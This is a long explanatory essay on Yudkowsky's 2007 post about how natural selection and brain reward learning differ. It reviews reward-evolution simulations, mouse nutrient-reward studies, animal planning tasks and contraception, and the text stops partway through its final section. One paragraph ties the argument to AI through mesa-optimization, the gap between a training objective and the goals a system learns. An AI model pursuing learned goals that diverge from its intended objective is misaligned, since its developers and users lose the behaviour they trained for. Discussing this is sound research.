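# Yudkowsky's "Protein Reinforcement and DNA Consequentialism": what selection rewards and what its products learn to want

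## What the 2007 post argues

"Protein Reinforcement and DNA Consequentialism" is a short essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning, posted on the blog Overcoming Bias on 13 November 2007. It concerns two kinds of learning in living things. Natural selection changes a species over many generations, according to which variants leave descendants, while a brain changes within one lifetime, according to signals that arrive soon after an action, such as the detection of calories in food. Selection builds the brain and sets its signals, but the brain does not learn from this what selection was favouring. An animal comes to want calories, and selection favoured that want only because past animals that got enough calories had more young.

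Natural selection occurs because organisms make copies of themselves and the copying sometimes goes wrong. The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides explained in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992) that most errors interfere with reproduction and a few improve it. Harmful variants become rarer, while helpful ones spread until they replace the alternatives. Over a long enough time, the helpful changes build up into unplanned working parts, such as an eye, which biologists call adaptations.

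Selection rewards inclusive genetic fitness, which is how well a gene spreads, counting both the copies its bearer passes on and the copies relatives pass on because of the bearer. Relatives count because they are more likely than strangers to carry the same gene. Only variation within the species matters here, so chimpanzees don't count as kin, even though humans share 95% of their genes with them, as Yudkowsky notes in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007). A sister counts as one-half because any variant in a person's genome has a 50% chance of being in hers too. A gene that makes its bearer help a sister can therefore spread when half the number of extra offspring she has is greater than the number the bearer loses by helping.

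Yudkowsky thinks most brains do reinforcement learning, which he defines as repeating policies similar to ones that brought reward before. When an animal's action has a good result, an internal reward signal registers it and makes similar actions more likely. The animal doesn't need to know why the result is good.

### Slow and general, fast and narrow

Yudkowsky writes of DNA as if it were a very slow learner. A simple beneficial mutation takes hundreds of generations to spread through a population, and complex machinery whose parts depend on each other takes thousands or even millions of generations to evolve. A squirrel would do better if it knew where the nuts are, but individual nut trees don't live long enough for genes to track them, so selection can only supply an organ that learns where the nuts are.

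Brains learn faster than selection does, but they learn few kinds of thing. A squirrel's brain learns where the nut trees are but will never work out how to build a glider, whereas selection has been slowly turning flying squirrels into gliders. In Yudkowsky's account, mutations that helped a little with one task, such as remembering trees, accumulated into equipment for that task. He does not regard the squirrel as a general learner with a limit imposed on it. A commenter under the post countered that learning takes time and energy, so in a steady environment selection should favour animals that are born already knowing what to do.

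The post's main example, a male squirrel eating a nut, shows how broad selection is by contrast. He chews, swallows and digests the nut. His body burns some of the calories and turns others into fat, which it burns through the winter. He survives and mates with a female, and his sperm fertilises her egg. Months after he eats the nut, she gives birth to a young squirrel that carries half of his genes. According to Yudkowsky, only a human brain can picture this chain, from digestion to winter survival, mating and heredity, or even connect its first step with its last.

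Selection still exploits the whole chain, because squirrels that ate well did leave more young, and today's squirrels have their genes. No one had to foresee any of these steps. Evolutionary theorists have to reason hard and abstractly to see, for instance, why an animal can benefit from helping others who will later help it, but genes for such behaviour can spread in animals that understand none of this. The process takes, in Yudkowsky's words, "millions of years and billions of dead bodies".

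### What the calorie sensor stores

Evolution seems to have arrived at reinforcement learning repeatedly. For food, it needs several parts. The brain has to group similar tastes, so that what an animal learns about one nut carries over to others like it. The body needs a sensor for calories and indigestion, which Yudkowsky places in the stomach, admitting that he is simplifying. Some mechanism also has to strengthen the urge to eat after a good result, and he suggests long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in the strength of connections between nerve cells. These parts are not trivial to evolve, but they are far easier to evolve than a brain that accurately models digestion, let alone births many months away. One commenter thought the system might also be modular, so that evolution could reuse it with new inputs.

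Once the sensor is in place, Yudkowsky says, the DNA embodies an "implicit belief" that calories lead to reproduction. The squirrel's brain learns which tastes go with calories, and a few bad meals can change what it has learned, so the squirrel will soon stop eating a kind of nut that has no calories. It never learns that calories lead to reproduction, because that link is built in by its genes, and only generations of selection can change it. The squirrel would therefore carry on eating even if calories stopped helping squirrels to reproduce.

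Yudkowsky argues that rewarding reproduction directly would make learning too slow. An animal could learn to like foods according to how many young it had, and it would lose its taste for candy once candy stopped helping. A bird could wait to see which ways of flapping led to more eggs. But a reinforcement learner learns nothing until a result it can detect has arrived, and a bird needs to correct its flapping now, so it tracks which movements make it lurch. Yudkowsky stops there, but even a very patient squirrel would learn badly from reproduction, because it eats many meals and does much else before a litter arrives, and the size of the litter gives hardly any hint about which of those things helped.

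A brain that could accurately imagine the results of its actions could choose between them without waiting to see what happened. Yudkowsky calls this consequentialist reasoning, which means working backward from a goal to the actions that would achieve it. Two days later, in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), he gave the example of someone who wants chocolate. The supermarket has chocolate, getting there requires a car, and driving requires keys, so the person pockets the keys. If the radio then reports that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, the person can drop the whole plan before leaving the house. A creature that learned only from reward would have to make the trip and find the shelves empty, perhaps several times. Yudkowsky cites a 1970 experiment by Döhl with keys and locked boxes as evidence that chimpanzees have a modest version of this ability,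 but he thinks they have nothing close to the reasoning needed to connect food to fitness.

Most of the brains in the post imagine very little. Like DNA, they learn from actual consequences, but only from near ones, which don't always favor reproduction. This reinforcement learning is easy to leave out of the argument. MinibearRex (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] Protein Reinforcement and DNA Consequentialism*, passed on a wiki summary in which DNA learns from actual consequences and brains simply imagine them.

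Yudkowsky closes with three ways reward could separate from reproduction. Calories might become bad for the animal, sexual pleasure might stop going together with reproduction, or the animal might live among marketers who work out what triggers its reward signals and design products to trigger them. Marketers are a special case because they have a reason to look for whatever sets off the signal most strongly, whether or not it does the buyer any good, while a change in the food supply separates reward from reproduction by accident.

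### Causes made of ancestors

Much of the framework came from Tooby and Cosmides, who helped to found modern evolutionary psychology. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* traces the field's breakthrough to wide attention to the 1992 volume *The Adapted Mind*. In their chapter of that volume, they described organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than fitness-maximizers. Organisms run the mechanisms that past selection built, whether or not those mechanisms help now. If Susan salts her eggs, they wrote, we should ask what machinery for liking salt she inherited, and how that machinery matched the need for salt and its availability in the Pleistocene. They considered it a mistake to ask how salting her eggs increases her fitness.

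Yudkowsky took the title of another 2007 post, *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, from Tooby and Cosmides, and cited their chapter. He applied the phrase to taste buds, which he described as molecular sensors connected to reinforcement circuitry. The taste for sugar and fat spread because ancestors who had it reproduced. Taste buds have not changed, but in rich countries today that taste can lead people to eat chocolate and so to have worse health and fewer children. Tooby and Cosmides had already guessed that evolved minds have modest goals, such as staying warm or protecting an infant. "Protein Reinforcement" mainly adds Yudkowsky's explanation for this, that a brain can learn only from results it can detect fairly soon.

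The post is a follow-up to Yudkowsky's *Evolutionary Psychology* (2007), which distinguishes the evolutionary cause of an emotion from its cognitive cause. Anger exists because angry ancestors had more children, but that doesn't mean an angry person is subconsciously trying to have children. The evolutionary cause of anger is a statistical fact about ancestors, while a cognitive cause is something physically present in the brain, such as a plan or a surge of hormones. Similarly, people build a toaster because they want toast, but the toaster doesn't contain that desire.

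Talk of what DNA "believes" looks careless after such a strict distinction, and a commenter mocked the idea that DNA embodies truths beyond a squirrel's understanding. The commenter pointed out that a dropped brick, which has no brain, moves exactly as general relativity requires, while a human would need half an hour to do the calculation. If behaving in line with a truth is enough to embody it, then everything embodies the laws of nature and the word means nothing.

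This seems right about selection as a process. Variants that copy themselves more become more common, which takes no more knowledge than falling does. Tooby and Cosmides compare it to water running downhill. But selection shaped the calorie sensor, whereas a brick does not owe its structure to the law by which it falls. The sensor exists because calories led to offspring. If salt had been scarce and calories plentiful, ancestors with a different sensor would have left more young, so the sensor carries information about the ancestral world. Unlike a falling brick, it can also be mistaken, in a fairly plain sense, when it rewards calories where they do harm.

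This is a belief only in a limited sense, because the animal can't combine the assumption in its wiring with new information. If it really believed that calories lead to offspring, it could learn that food is now plentiful and eat less. "Stored assumption" would be a safer name, and is enough for Yudkowsky's argument.

### Why evolution did not build fitness-seekers

Humans complicate this account because they *can* understand how a nut eventually leads to a litter. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, posted a day later, Yudkowsky asks why they still have motives besides fitness. He imagines agents who care only about inclusive fitness. They would have sex only to reproduce and eat only because they had reasoned that food serves reproduction. A grandmother would look after her grandchildren until she became a net drain on the family, and then kill herself.

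Yudkowsky holds that such a creature is possible in principle. Some people object that it would starve without a separate drive to eat. He replies that it would eat because it would know that starving prevents reproduction. Similarly, he argues that it would be curious if it knew that open-ended inquiry had benefited its ancestors. Evolution would only have to supply the concept of fitness and a library of facts about what promotes it.

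Tooby and Cosmides disagreed, writing that a goal like "maximize your fitness" is "probably impossible to instantiate in any computational system". The disagreement may be narrower than it looks. Biologists can state the goal, so a brain can at least represent it. Acting on it is much harder, because fitness has no taste or appearance and depends on nearly everything an animal does. Yudkowsky concedes that an agent without detailed knowledge of how reproduction succeeds would fail badly at maximizing fitness. His imagined creature would work only if something gave it that knowledge beforehand, so his "in principle" claim depends heavily on this assumption.

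Yudkowsky argues that reinforcement learning instead came first, by millions of years. By the time human ancestors could plan across many domains, they already had rewards for eating, sex, helping siblings, winning arguments and much else, and they used planning to pursue those rewards. People reasoned about how to get more calories and sex with no idea of inclusive fitness, and eventually they invented cookies and condoms. The single criterion of inclusive fitness had turned into what he calls "a thousand shards of desire", and he is glad to be one of the results.

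Yudkowsky explains separately why these rewards arose and why they survived once planning appeared. Early brains could use only short-term desires, so the rewards that guided them had to be close at hand. He attributes the rewards' survival to the explanation he ranks first, that evolution cannot refactor, a programmer's term for reorganising code while keeping what it does. A human engineer who had just invented a planner would have replaced the old rewards with one goal and a list of facts. Evolution instead attached the planner to the existing rewards, which he calls a "relatively simple hack". He allows that another billion years of selection might produce true fitness-maximizers.

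An optimizer other than evolution could face one of the two limits without the other, which gives two cases that Yudkowsky does not separate. A designer who can rewrite everything at once is free to refactor, but if the learners it starts with respond only to quick feedback, it still has to give them near goals and remember to remove them later. If a process instead starts with capable planners and adjusts them in small steps, the planners could use a distant goal but may keep whatever goals they already have.

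### "Consequentialist", and the missing argument about AI

Yudkowsky uses "consequentialist" for anything that chooses actions by predicting their results, whether its aims are good or bad. In moral philosophy the word means someone who judges acts by their results. In November 2021 someone asked where Yudkowsky's usage came from, in the Effective Altruism Forum comments on a published conversation between him and the AI researcher Richard Ngo. A commenter replied that it was probably Yudkowsky's own coinage and that the earliest instance they could see was "Protein Reinforcement and DNA Consequentialism". This is only one commenter's search, but nobody in the thread offered an earlier case.

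The title stretches the word "consequentialism" further, since DNA predicts nothing. Yudkowsky admits in the sequel that selection only "sort-of" reasons this way, by depending on what actually happens. He was clearer in the 2021 conversation, when Ngo asked where the consequentialism in a cat was supposed to be. Yudkowsky answered, in a paraphrase by his colleague Nate Soares, that the consequentialism comes partly from the cat's brain and partly from its evolutionary history.

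Neither 2007 post makes an explicit argument about the goals of AI systems. "Protein Reinforcement" mentions artificial general intelligence once, in a parenthesis noting that a program for mapping nut trees is easier to write. A commenter wondered whether machines built by creatures with such blindly made desires would be blind too. Yudkowsky drew the comparison elsewhere. In an undated later comment, he describes humans as the outcome of "training" on inclusive genetic fitness, who then came to prefer ice cream, a food that did not exist in the ancestral environment. Researchers have since analysed the same gap between training objective and learned goals in machine learning, under the name mesa-optimization. Applying the 2007 argument to AI requires the further premise that training a network resembles natural selection in the respects that matter. Yudkowsky did not state or defend that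 premise in either post.

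## Simulations in which reward signals evolve

Yudkowsky argued that animals don't learn directly from reproduction because it would take too long. Suppose an animal averages 4.0 young in a season when it eats one kind of nut and 4.2 when it eats another, and the number of young follows a Poisson distribution, so the variance equals the mean. After n seasons on each nut, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is √(8.2/n). The true difference of 0.2 reaches two standard errors, a common rough test for distinguishing a real difference from chance, only when n is 820. The animal would need 1,640 breeding seasons to compare two nuts, and the rest of its life would have to stay the same throughout.

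Selection can make the comparison because it acts on many animals. Suppose that in a population of 10,000, each individual inherits one copy of each gene from a single parent, and a variant that leads its bearers to the better nut gives them 5% more young. About nine in ten such variants die out by chance while rare, but one that survives this stage will spread to almost the whole population in about 370 generations, or 3.7 million lives.

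These figures suggest that a reward for reproduction would teach an animal very slowly. A more immediate reward wouldn't necessarily lead to more young, though, because it can teach the wrong thing. Researchers can test this in simulations by giving otherwise identical learners different rewards and measuring how well each one does.

### The best reward for a given learner

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treated the choice of reward as an optimization problem. They start with a particular learner, a range of environments, a measure of fitness and a set of possible reward functions, each of which assigns a number to every situation the learner can be in. The learner begins life in an environment drawn at random from the range and learns from its reward until it dies. Its life is a history, h, which the fitness measure scores as F(h). The optimal reward function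 is the one with the highest expected score:

r* = argmax E[F(h)]

Here the maximum is over reward functions, and the expectation is over environments and over chance events within each life. The learner never receives F(h). One candidate reward is fitness, given as it accrues, so by definition the optimal reward can't do worse than that. The experiments tested whether any other reward does better, and by how much.

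Their first experiment put an agent in a 6 by 6 grid with internal barriers, food in one corner and water in another. The locations of food and water changed between lifetimes but not within one. Eating stopped the agent's hunger for one step, and each step without hunger added one to its fitness. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After a drink, thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The agent used Q-learning, a method that estimates the future reward from each action in each situation and usually takes the action with the highest estimate.

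Singh and his co-authors tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Each function gave one value to each combination of hunger and thirst, and these were the values of the best one:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| **Not hungry** | 1.0 | 0.5 |

This reward penalizes thirst, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. It beat every reward based on fitness alone, which could distinguish only between hungry and not hungry, whatever values the researchers tried for those two states. The bottom row does the opposite and gives an agent that isn't hungry more reward for being thirsty, but agents were so rarely free of hunger that the researchers ignored that row when they measured the thirst penalty.

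A hungry agent's penalty for being thirsty is 0.04, the difference between −0.01 and −0.05. Every reward that beat the best fitness-based one penalized thirst, but fitness peaked sharply when the penalty was 0.04. Some other rewards kept agents free of thirst far more of the time, but those agents didn't eat enough.

The penalty probably helps because it makes the benefit of drinking immediate. If only meals bring reward, the benefit comes after the agent has walked back to the food and eaten, and Q-learning passes the credit back one step at a time. An agent that lived long enough wouldn't need the penalty. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up to the 2009 paper, accept that a simple fitness reward would eventually produce fitness-maximizing behaviour, given unlimited time, a stable environment and a suitable learning method.

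### Boxes, worms and a planner with a bad model

The other experiment in the 2009 paper replaced the food and water with two boxes. A closed box contained food, but once the agent opened it, the agent had one step to eat the food before it escaped. In one version, no food appeared for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so a reward for eating could teach the agent nothing about boxes during that time. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.01 when one box was half open and −0.05 otherwise. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening boxes and were ready to eat the food when it appeared. Agents with the best fitness-based reward had to start learning at that point, and mostly ended up staying beside one box when they could have run between the two.

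The researchers designed this world so that running between boxes would be advantageous. An open box took ten steps on average to close, a figure they chose because the trip to the other box was shorter. They also decided which features a reward could depend on, and included the state of the boxes. So the experiment shows that a reward for something like play can outperform a reward for fitness, but not how often that happens in nature.

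The follow-up paper added a case in which a longer life would not have helped. An agent searches three dead-end corridors for a worm. When it eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other corridors, out of sight until the agent gets there. The agent builds a model of the world from experience and uses it to work out the best action at every step. But the model uses only what the agent observes at that moment, so it keeps predicting worms where the agent has found them before.

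When the planner was rewarded only for eating, it got stuck and ate an average of 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps, while an agent that moved at random ate 60.5. The planner ate 408.7 with the best reward, which gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to doing things the agent had not done recently in the same place.

That result is relevant to the creature Yudkowsky imagined, which cares only about fitness. The worm-hunting agent could plan, but it still did poorly with the fitness reward because its model of the world was wrong. Singh and colleagues quote a related argument by the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels. They argue that an agent that fully understood how the world works would do strictly better if it valued only the number of its descendants, but an agent without that understanding can do better if it also values things like food and sex. On this view, even an agent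 that can plan can benefit from proxies if it doesn't know enough about the world.

A proxy can therefore be the best design for a limited learner. Yudkowsky's leading explanation for why human rewards persisted after planning evolved is that evolution can't reorganize existing designs. The researchers didn't have that limitation. They could install any reward in the set, including fitness, and a proxy still did best. So the gap between what selection favours and what an animal pursues need not be a design flaw, at least in short-lived animals that understand little. His explanation may still be needed for humans, who understand far more.

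A simulation can also remove the delay. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes rewarding agents directly for the survival and copying of their genes. One version rewards an agent for every related genotype that is alive, in proportion to how closely it matches the agent's own. Another adds reward for related births and subtracts it for related deaths. A program can calculate these rewards because it can read every genome in its world, whereas no brain could measure them. The noise would remain, though, since most births and deaths around an agent have little to do with what it has just done.

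### Inherited goals and learned behaviour

Singh and colleagues found good rewards by trying thousands of them. Natural selection can't do that, and it might not find the same ones. David Ackley and Michael Littman had already let goals evolve in a simulation of agents that look for food and avoid predators on a grid, reported in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1992). As Mitchell and Forrest (1993) describe it in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, each agent has two small neural networks. One rates how good the agent's current situation is, and its settings stay as the agent inherited them. The other chooses moves, starting from inherited settings and learning to repeat moves that raise the rating. Agents that eat enough and stay alive can reproduce, without being scored for fitness.

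In the original paper, populations with both learning and evolution lasted longest on average before dying out. Those with learning alone lasted almost as long, and those with evolution alone died out much sooner. The paper gave no learning rates or statistical tests, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo rebuilt the simulation for *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and ran 4,000 trials of each kind. Populations lasted an average of 1,075 steps with both, 1,015 with learning alone and 837 with evolution alone, less than the 864 steps for agents that wandered at random.

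Evolution thus added about 6% to what learning achieved without it, which only weakly supports the idea that evolved goals help much. But the trials stopped at 2,000 steps, so selection had little time to act. The design of the learner mattered more. When the researchers replaced the neural networks with short lists of adjustable rules, populations with both learning and evolution lasted 202 steps longer.

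In Ackley and Littman's much longer runs, the genes that made agents rate food as good at first hardly varied across the population, while the genes for their initial behaviour varied more. Later this reversed. By then agents were born with a tendency to approach food, so it mattered less whether they also rated food highly. Ackley and Littman called a related effect "shielding", in which good inborn behaviour protects bad learning goals from selection.

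Yudkowsky thought reward might separate from reproduction in three ways, all involving a change in the animal's circumstances. In simulation, goals drifted even though the environment's rules stayed the same, because selection acts on a goal only through the behaviour it produces. If the inborn behaviour later stopped working, agents would have to learn a replacement using goals that selection had long stopped maintaining.

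In Kanagawa and Doya's *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), agents inherit a reward function but no behaviour. Each starts life with a random network and must learn to feed itself. Agents with little energy are more likely to die, and those with plenty are more likely to have a child. The child receives 40% of its parent's energy and a randomly altered copy of two reward weights, one for eating and one for the force of its movements. The weights began near zero. The researchers ran the simulation five times, each for about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations.

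Nearly all the food weights became positive, although no one had programmed food to be rewarding. Movement uses energy, so the researchers had expected agents to evolve a slight dislike of moving. That happened in three runs, but in the other two, agents evolved a strong liking for it. Kanagawa and Doya guess that this liking gets newborns exploring before their first meal, though it could disrupt agents that already know how to forage. In a smaller world where food was easy to find, selection was weak and the food reward stayed small.

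They also added a poisonous food that drained energy. In most runs, agents evolved a positive reward for eating it, smaller than the reward for normal food, and the populations still survived. Evolution can leave a harmful reward in place, even in the environment where it evolved, if the harm is small enough or other rewards make up for it.

Predators are the extreme case of the delay problem, since an animal can't learn from being killed. In Kanagawa and Doya's *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025), prey often evolved a negative reward for seeing a predator, and this reward was more negative when predators had larger mouths, which made prey easier to catch. But in two of the five runs with medium-sized mouths, most prey evolved a positive reward for seeing predators, along with a strong reward for being near other prey. In another run, the population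 split into a lineage that tended to group together and one that tended to turn away from predators, and the second eventually became more numerous. The rules for birth and death were the same in all of these runs, so knowing what selection favours would not be enough to predict what the agents come to like.

### When the environment changes

Most of these simulations evaluate rewards in the same kind of environment that selected them. They therefore provide little evidence about distribution shift, a change between the conditions in which a system was selected or trained and those in which it later acts. Yudkowsky expects the problems to arise under this kind of change.

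In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey (2024) made conditions harder for a simulated population, which then gave up a harmful behaviour it had found rewarding. However, parents in this simulation adjust their reward function based on their own experience before passing it on, which a squirrel can't do.

Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, had language models write and revise reward functions, then tested the resulting behaviours on ten new tasks in a simulated card game. Agents that learned to choose among these old behaviours did better after 10,000 practice episodes than agents trained from scratch did after 20,000. But the first group practised with rewards for the new tasks, so the test measured whether the old behaviours were still useful, not what the old rewards would have led agents to do.

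Suppose the hungry-thirsty world changed so that thirst no longer prevented eating, but agents kept the best reward from the original experiment, including its penalty for thirst. The fittest agent would now stay by the food and never drink. An agent that had stopped learning would keep walking to the water and miss meals on every trip.

An agent that was still learning would probably give up water, because the penalty for thirst is so small. A drink prevents thirst for ten steps on average, which avoids at most about 10 × 0.04 = 0.4 in penalties. The round trip takes at least ten steps, in which the agent could eat five times, even if it had to become hungry again between meals. Each meal eaten while thirsty is worth 1.0. The penalty would have to be more than ten times larger to make the trip worthwhile.

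So a leftover proxy may do little damage if it is weak and the animal can still learn. But the agent in this example, unlike the squirrel, also gets a large reward for what counts as its fitness, and that reward would draw it away from the water.

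## Evidence from animals and people

A simulated animal has whatever rewards its programmer gives it, so simulations can't show which rewards real animals have. Yudkowsky assumes that a squirrel learns which tastes to seek from a calorie signal in its body, that animals rarely plan several steps back from a goal, and that people want things other than fitness. The evidence is best for the calorie signal, because experimenters can separate what a mouse tastes from what reaches its gut.

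### Calories without taste

Sugar is both sweet and full of calories, so an animal that learns to seek it might be responding to either. In *Food reward in the absence of taste receptor signaling*, de Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues (2008) separated the two by using mice without TRPM5, a protein that taste cells need to detect sweetness. According to Scitizen's account of the experiment, *Food Reward in the Absence of Taste Receptor Signaling* (2008), the mice had access to a bottle for 30 minutes a day. It held sucrose on some days and water on others, and each had its own place in the cage. At first the mice drank both equally, but over several days they came to prefer the sucrose. In a final test with water in both places, they drank almost entirely from the side where the sucrose had been. A second group of mice that couldn't taste sweetness got sucralose, a sweetener with no calories,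 and developed no preference.

Sucrose also raised the sweet-blind mice's levels of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward, while sucralose did not. In normal mice both raised dopamine, so sweetness is apparently rewarding too, even without calories.

Not all the mice learned. In *The Insular Cortex Controls Food Preferences Independently of Taste Receptor Signaling*, Oliveira-Maia, de Araujo and colleagues (2012) used a similar procedure, with the sucrose on the side each mouse had originally liked less. After six days of training, five of the seven mice whose brain activity they recorded preferred the sucrose. Mice in these experiments also learned to prefer a place rather than a taste, which is only half of what the post describes.

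Grove, Hakimi and colleagues (2025), in *A lateralized pathway for associating nutrients with flavors*, tested the other half. They gave mice two drinks with different flavours. Licking one triggered an infusion of glucose through a tube into the stomach, and licking the other triggered an infusion of water. Preference for the glucose-paired flavour rose from 35% before training to 81% after six days. In mice with midbrain dopamine neurons silenced during training, it rose only from 48% to 53%. Those mice ate familiar caloric food as usual, so the silencing seems to have blocked learning rather than appetite.

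In a further test, the mice received no calories with either drink. The researchers used light to release dopamine in one part of the amygdala, starting 20 seconds after the mice drank one of the flavours, and the mice came to prefer that flavour. The dopamine signal can therefore create a preference for a flavour without any nourishment, as Yudkowsky's argument requires.

His argument also depends on reproduction coming too late to learn from. Dopamine began to rise about 48 seconds after food entered the stomach, and in pilot studies Grove and colleagues found that mice learned nothing from infusions separated in time from the flavour. But animals do learn to avoid a new flavour when illness follows it after a delay, as Carter (2025) explains, and silencing the dopamine neurons did not prevent this. So the longest delay over which a brain can learn depends on the kind of result. Selection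 seems to have produced a system for poisons that tolerates longer delays, perhaps helped by unfamiliar food being an obvious possible cause. No meal stands out in this way when a litter is born months and hundreds of meals later.

The main sugar sensors are beyond the stomach, not inside it, where Yudkowsky placed them. Berthoud, Morrison and colleagues (2021), in *Learning of food preferences*, review experiments in which rats learned to prefer a flavour paired with glucose only if the glucose could pass from the stomach into the intestine. The effect is strong enough that animals seek out bitter or sour drinks they would normally avoid.

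Berthoud and colleagues conclude that the gut detects the sugar molecule and not its energy. Fructose has as many calories as glucose, but rats learn a much weaker preference when it is infused into their stomachs, and some strains of mice learn none. Mice do learn a preference from MDG, a molecule similar to glucose that the body can't use for energy.

That can't be the whole explanation, because mice strongly prefer glucose to MDG in a direct comparison. In *Sugar Metabolism Regulates Flavor Preferences and Portal Glucose Sensing*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2018) paired one flavour with each, and preference for the glucose flavour rose from 43% to 92%. Glucose infused into the vein that runs from the gut to the liver also raised dopamine, but MDG did not. Each group had only five or six mice, but the difference was large. These results suggest that the brain also responds to glucose once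 the body starts using it.

After Zhang and colleagues swapped the two flavours, the same mice's preference for the flavour now paired with glucose rose from 8% to 78% over six more training sessions. This fits Yudkowsky's distinction between tastes, which an animal can relearn, and the reward that teaches them, which stays the same. But the reward is itself a set of stand-ins for calories, which are in turn a stand-in for offspring.

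Researchers can trigger one of these stand-ins directly. Buchanan, Rupprecht and colleagues (2022), in *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell*, studied cells in the upper intestine that send signals about sugar to the brain through the vagus nerve. They used light to silence these cells in mice that had learned to prefer sucrose to sucralose. The mice then took 58.9% of their drink from the sucrose bottle, compared with 90.8% for mice whose cells did not respond to the light. Activating the cells made mice drink more sucralose. This is a laboratory version of the marketers' products Yudkowsky warned about. Because the mice already had the preference before the silencing test, the test doesn't show that they needed these cells to learn it.

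The evidence in people is weaker. *Postingestive reward acts through behavioral reinforcement and is conserved in obesity* (2024) reports on 52 volunteers who ate two flavours of yogurt at home, one with added carbohydrate and one with almost no calories. They ate more of the caloric one but didn't rate it as more pleasant. *A Comparison of Mere-Exposure, Flavor–Flavor and Flavor–Nutrient Learning Strategies* (2026) tested whether adults would come to like legumes paired with rapeseed oil. Twelve exposures had no effect, but the oil provided only about 500 kilojoules (120 calories), which may have been too little for their bodies to detect.

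None of these experiments tests why calories became rewarding. The explanation that well-fed ancestors had more young is an inference from evolutionary theory, though a reward for eating did evolve this way in Kanagawa and Doya's simulation.

### Keys, locks and tools

In Döhl's 1970 task, as Yudkowsky describes it, a chimpanzee chooses between two keys. Each key opens the first of a series of five locked, transparent boxes, and each box before the last contains the key to the next. One series ends in food and the other does not. The chimpanzee can see what is in every box, so it could work backward from the food to the right key before opening anything.

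Chimpanzees can learn to choose the key that leads to food, but a correct choice isn't always evidence of planning. If the same key led to food every time, a chimpanzee could learn from reward alone to pick it, and so could the Q-learning agents in the simulations. The task is much better evidence of planning if the experimenter keeps changing which key opens which box, because then no key has a reliable history of reward. Yudkowsky doesn't say whether Döhl did that.

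Yudkowsky knew of no species outside the primates that could do the task. One commenter thought that crows, octopuses, and whales and dolphins could. Auersperg, Kacelnik and von Bayern ran the closest experiment in birds, reported in *Explorative Learning and Functional Inferences on a Five-Step Means-Means-End Problem* (2013). They gave ten Goffin's cockatoos a box of food held shut by five locks, each blocking the next, so the birds had to undo them in order. One bird that had never seen the box opened it within five sessions of up to 20 minutes each. Five more succeeded after watching another bird or practising with the locks a few at a time.

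A bird can open the series of locks without looking ahead. Only one lock is free to move at any moment, and a persistent bird that pulls at everything will eventually find it. Opening that lock frees the next one. Unlike the chimpanzees, the cockatoos never had to choose between two series. Food came only at the end, but birds that enjoy handling new objects could find each opened lock rewarding in itself, much as the best reward in Singh and colleagues' box experiment favoured a half-open box.

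The researchers' later tests are better evidence. They reordered the locks or disabled some, and in most cases the birds adjusted. A bird repeating a memorized routine would have kept working at locks that no longer held anything shut. The birds that adjusted must have been responding to what each lock did, though they might have seen what was in the way without imagining the whole sequence.

Later work with the same species leaves the question open. In *Innovative composite tool use by Goffin's cockatoos (Cacatua goffiniana)* (2022), birds had to use two objects together to solve a problem, and five of 11 did so at least once. Their speed improved suddenly rather than gradually, which the researchers considered inconsistent with typical associative learning. However, an animal that remembers exactly what it did just before its first success would also improve suddenly, even if it had not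 planned that success. In *Mechanical Problem Solving in Goffin's Cockatoos* (2024), Baum, Rössler and colleagues still describe the mechanisms behind such feats as "largely unknown".

New Caledonian crows provide a stronger case. Gruber and colleagues (2019) gave them tool problems with several stages, each hidden from the others, so a crow choosing a tool had to remember what it would need elsewhere. The problems also included decoys, such as a useless tool. The researchers concluded that the crows could plan several moves ahead. Past rewards might make a familiar tool attractive, but they wouldn't easily explain how a crow picks the tool that fits a problem it can't see.

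So Yudkowsky was probably wrong to doubt that any animals other than primates could plan like this. This only slightly weakens his argument, which requires only that no other animal can connect a meal with how many descendants it will have. None of these tasks requires anything close to that. A cockatoo that understood all five locks would still be using its understanding to get food, as Yudkowsky thinks human ancestors first did.

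### Contraception and children

People who argue about whether humans have departed from what selection favours often mix up three questions: whether humans value fitness for its own sake, whether their behaviour maximizes it, and whether the species has multiplied. The answers can differ, since someone might leave many descendants without thinking about genes, and a population can grow while most couples have fewer children than they could raise.

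Very few people seem to value fitness for its own sake. A man who did would donate sperm as often as clinics allowed. Wanting children is much more common, but it's a different desire. People who want two children often stop at two, and adoptive parents can love a child who carries none of their genes. Jacob Cannell, in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, replies that some people consciously pursue something like fitness, such as nobles who cared about their bloodlines. That is closer, but a niece counts half as much as a child toward inclusive fitness, and a noble who wanted an heir to the title wasn't weighing relatives that way.

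Whether behaviour maximizes fitness is harder to settle. Contraception lets people have sex without having children, and many use it to have small families. The United Nations estimates that the world average fell from 3.3 children per woman in 1990 to 2.3 in 2024. A population needs about 2.1 to replace itself, and many rich countries are below that. Still, small families could in principle increase fitness if parents with fewer children raised them so much better that the parents ended up with more grandchildren.

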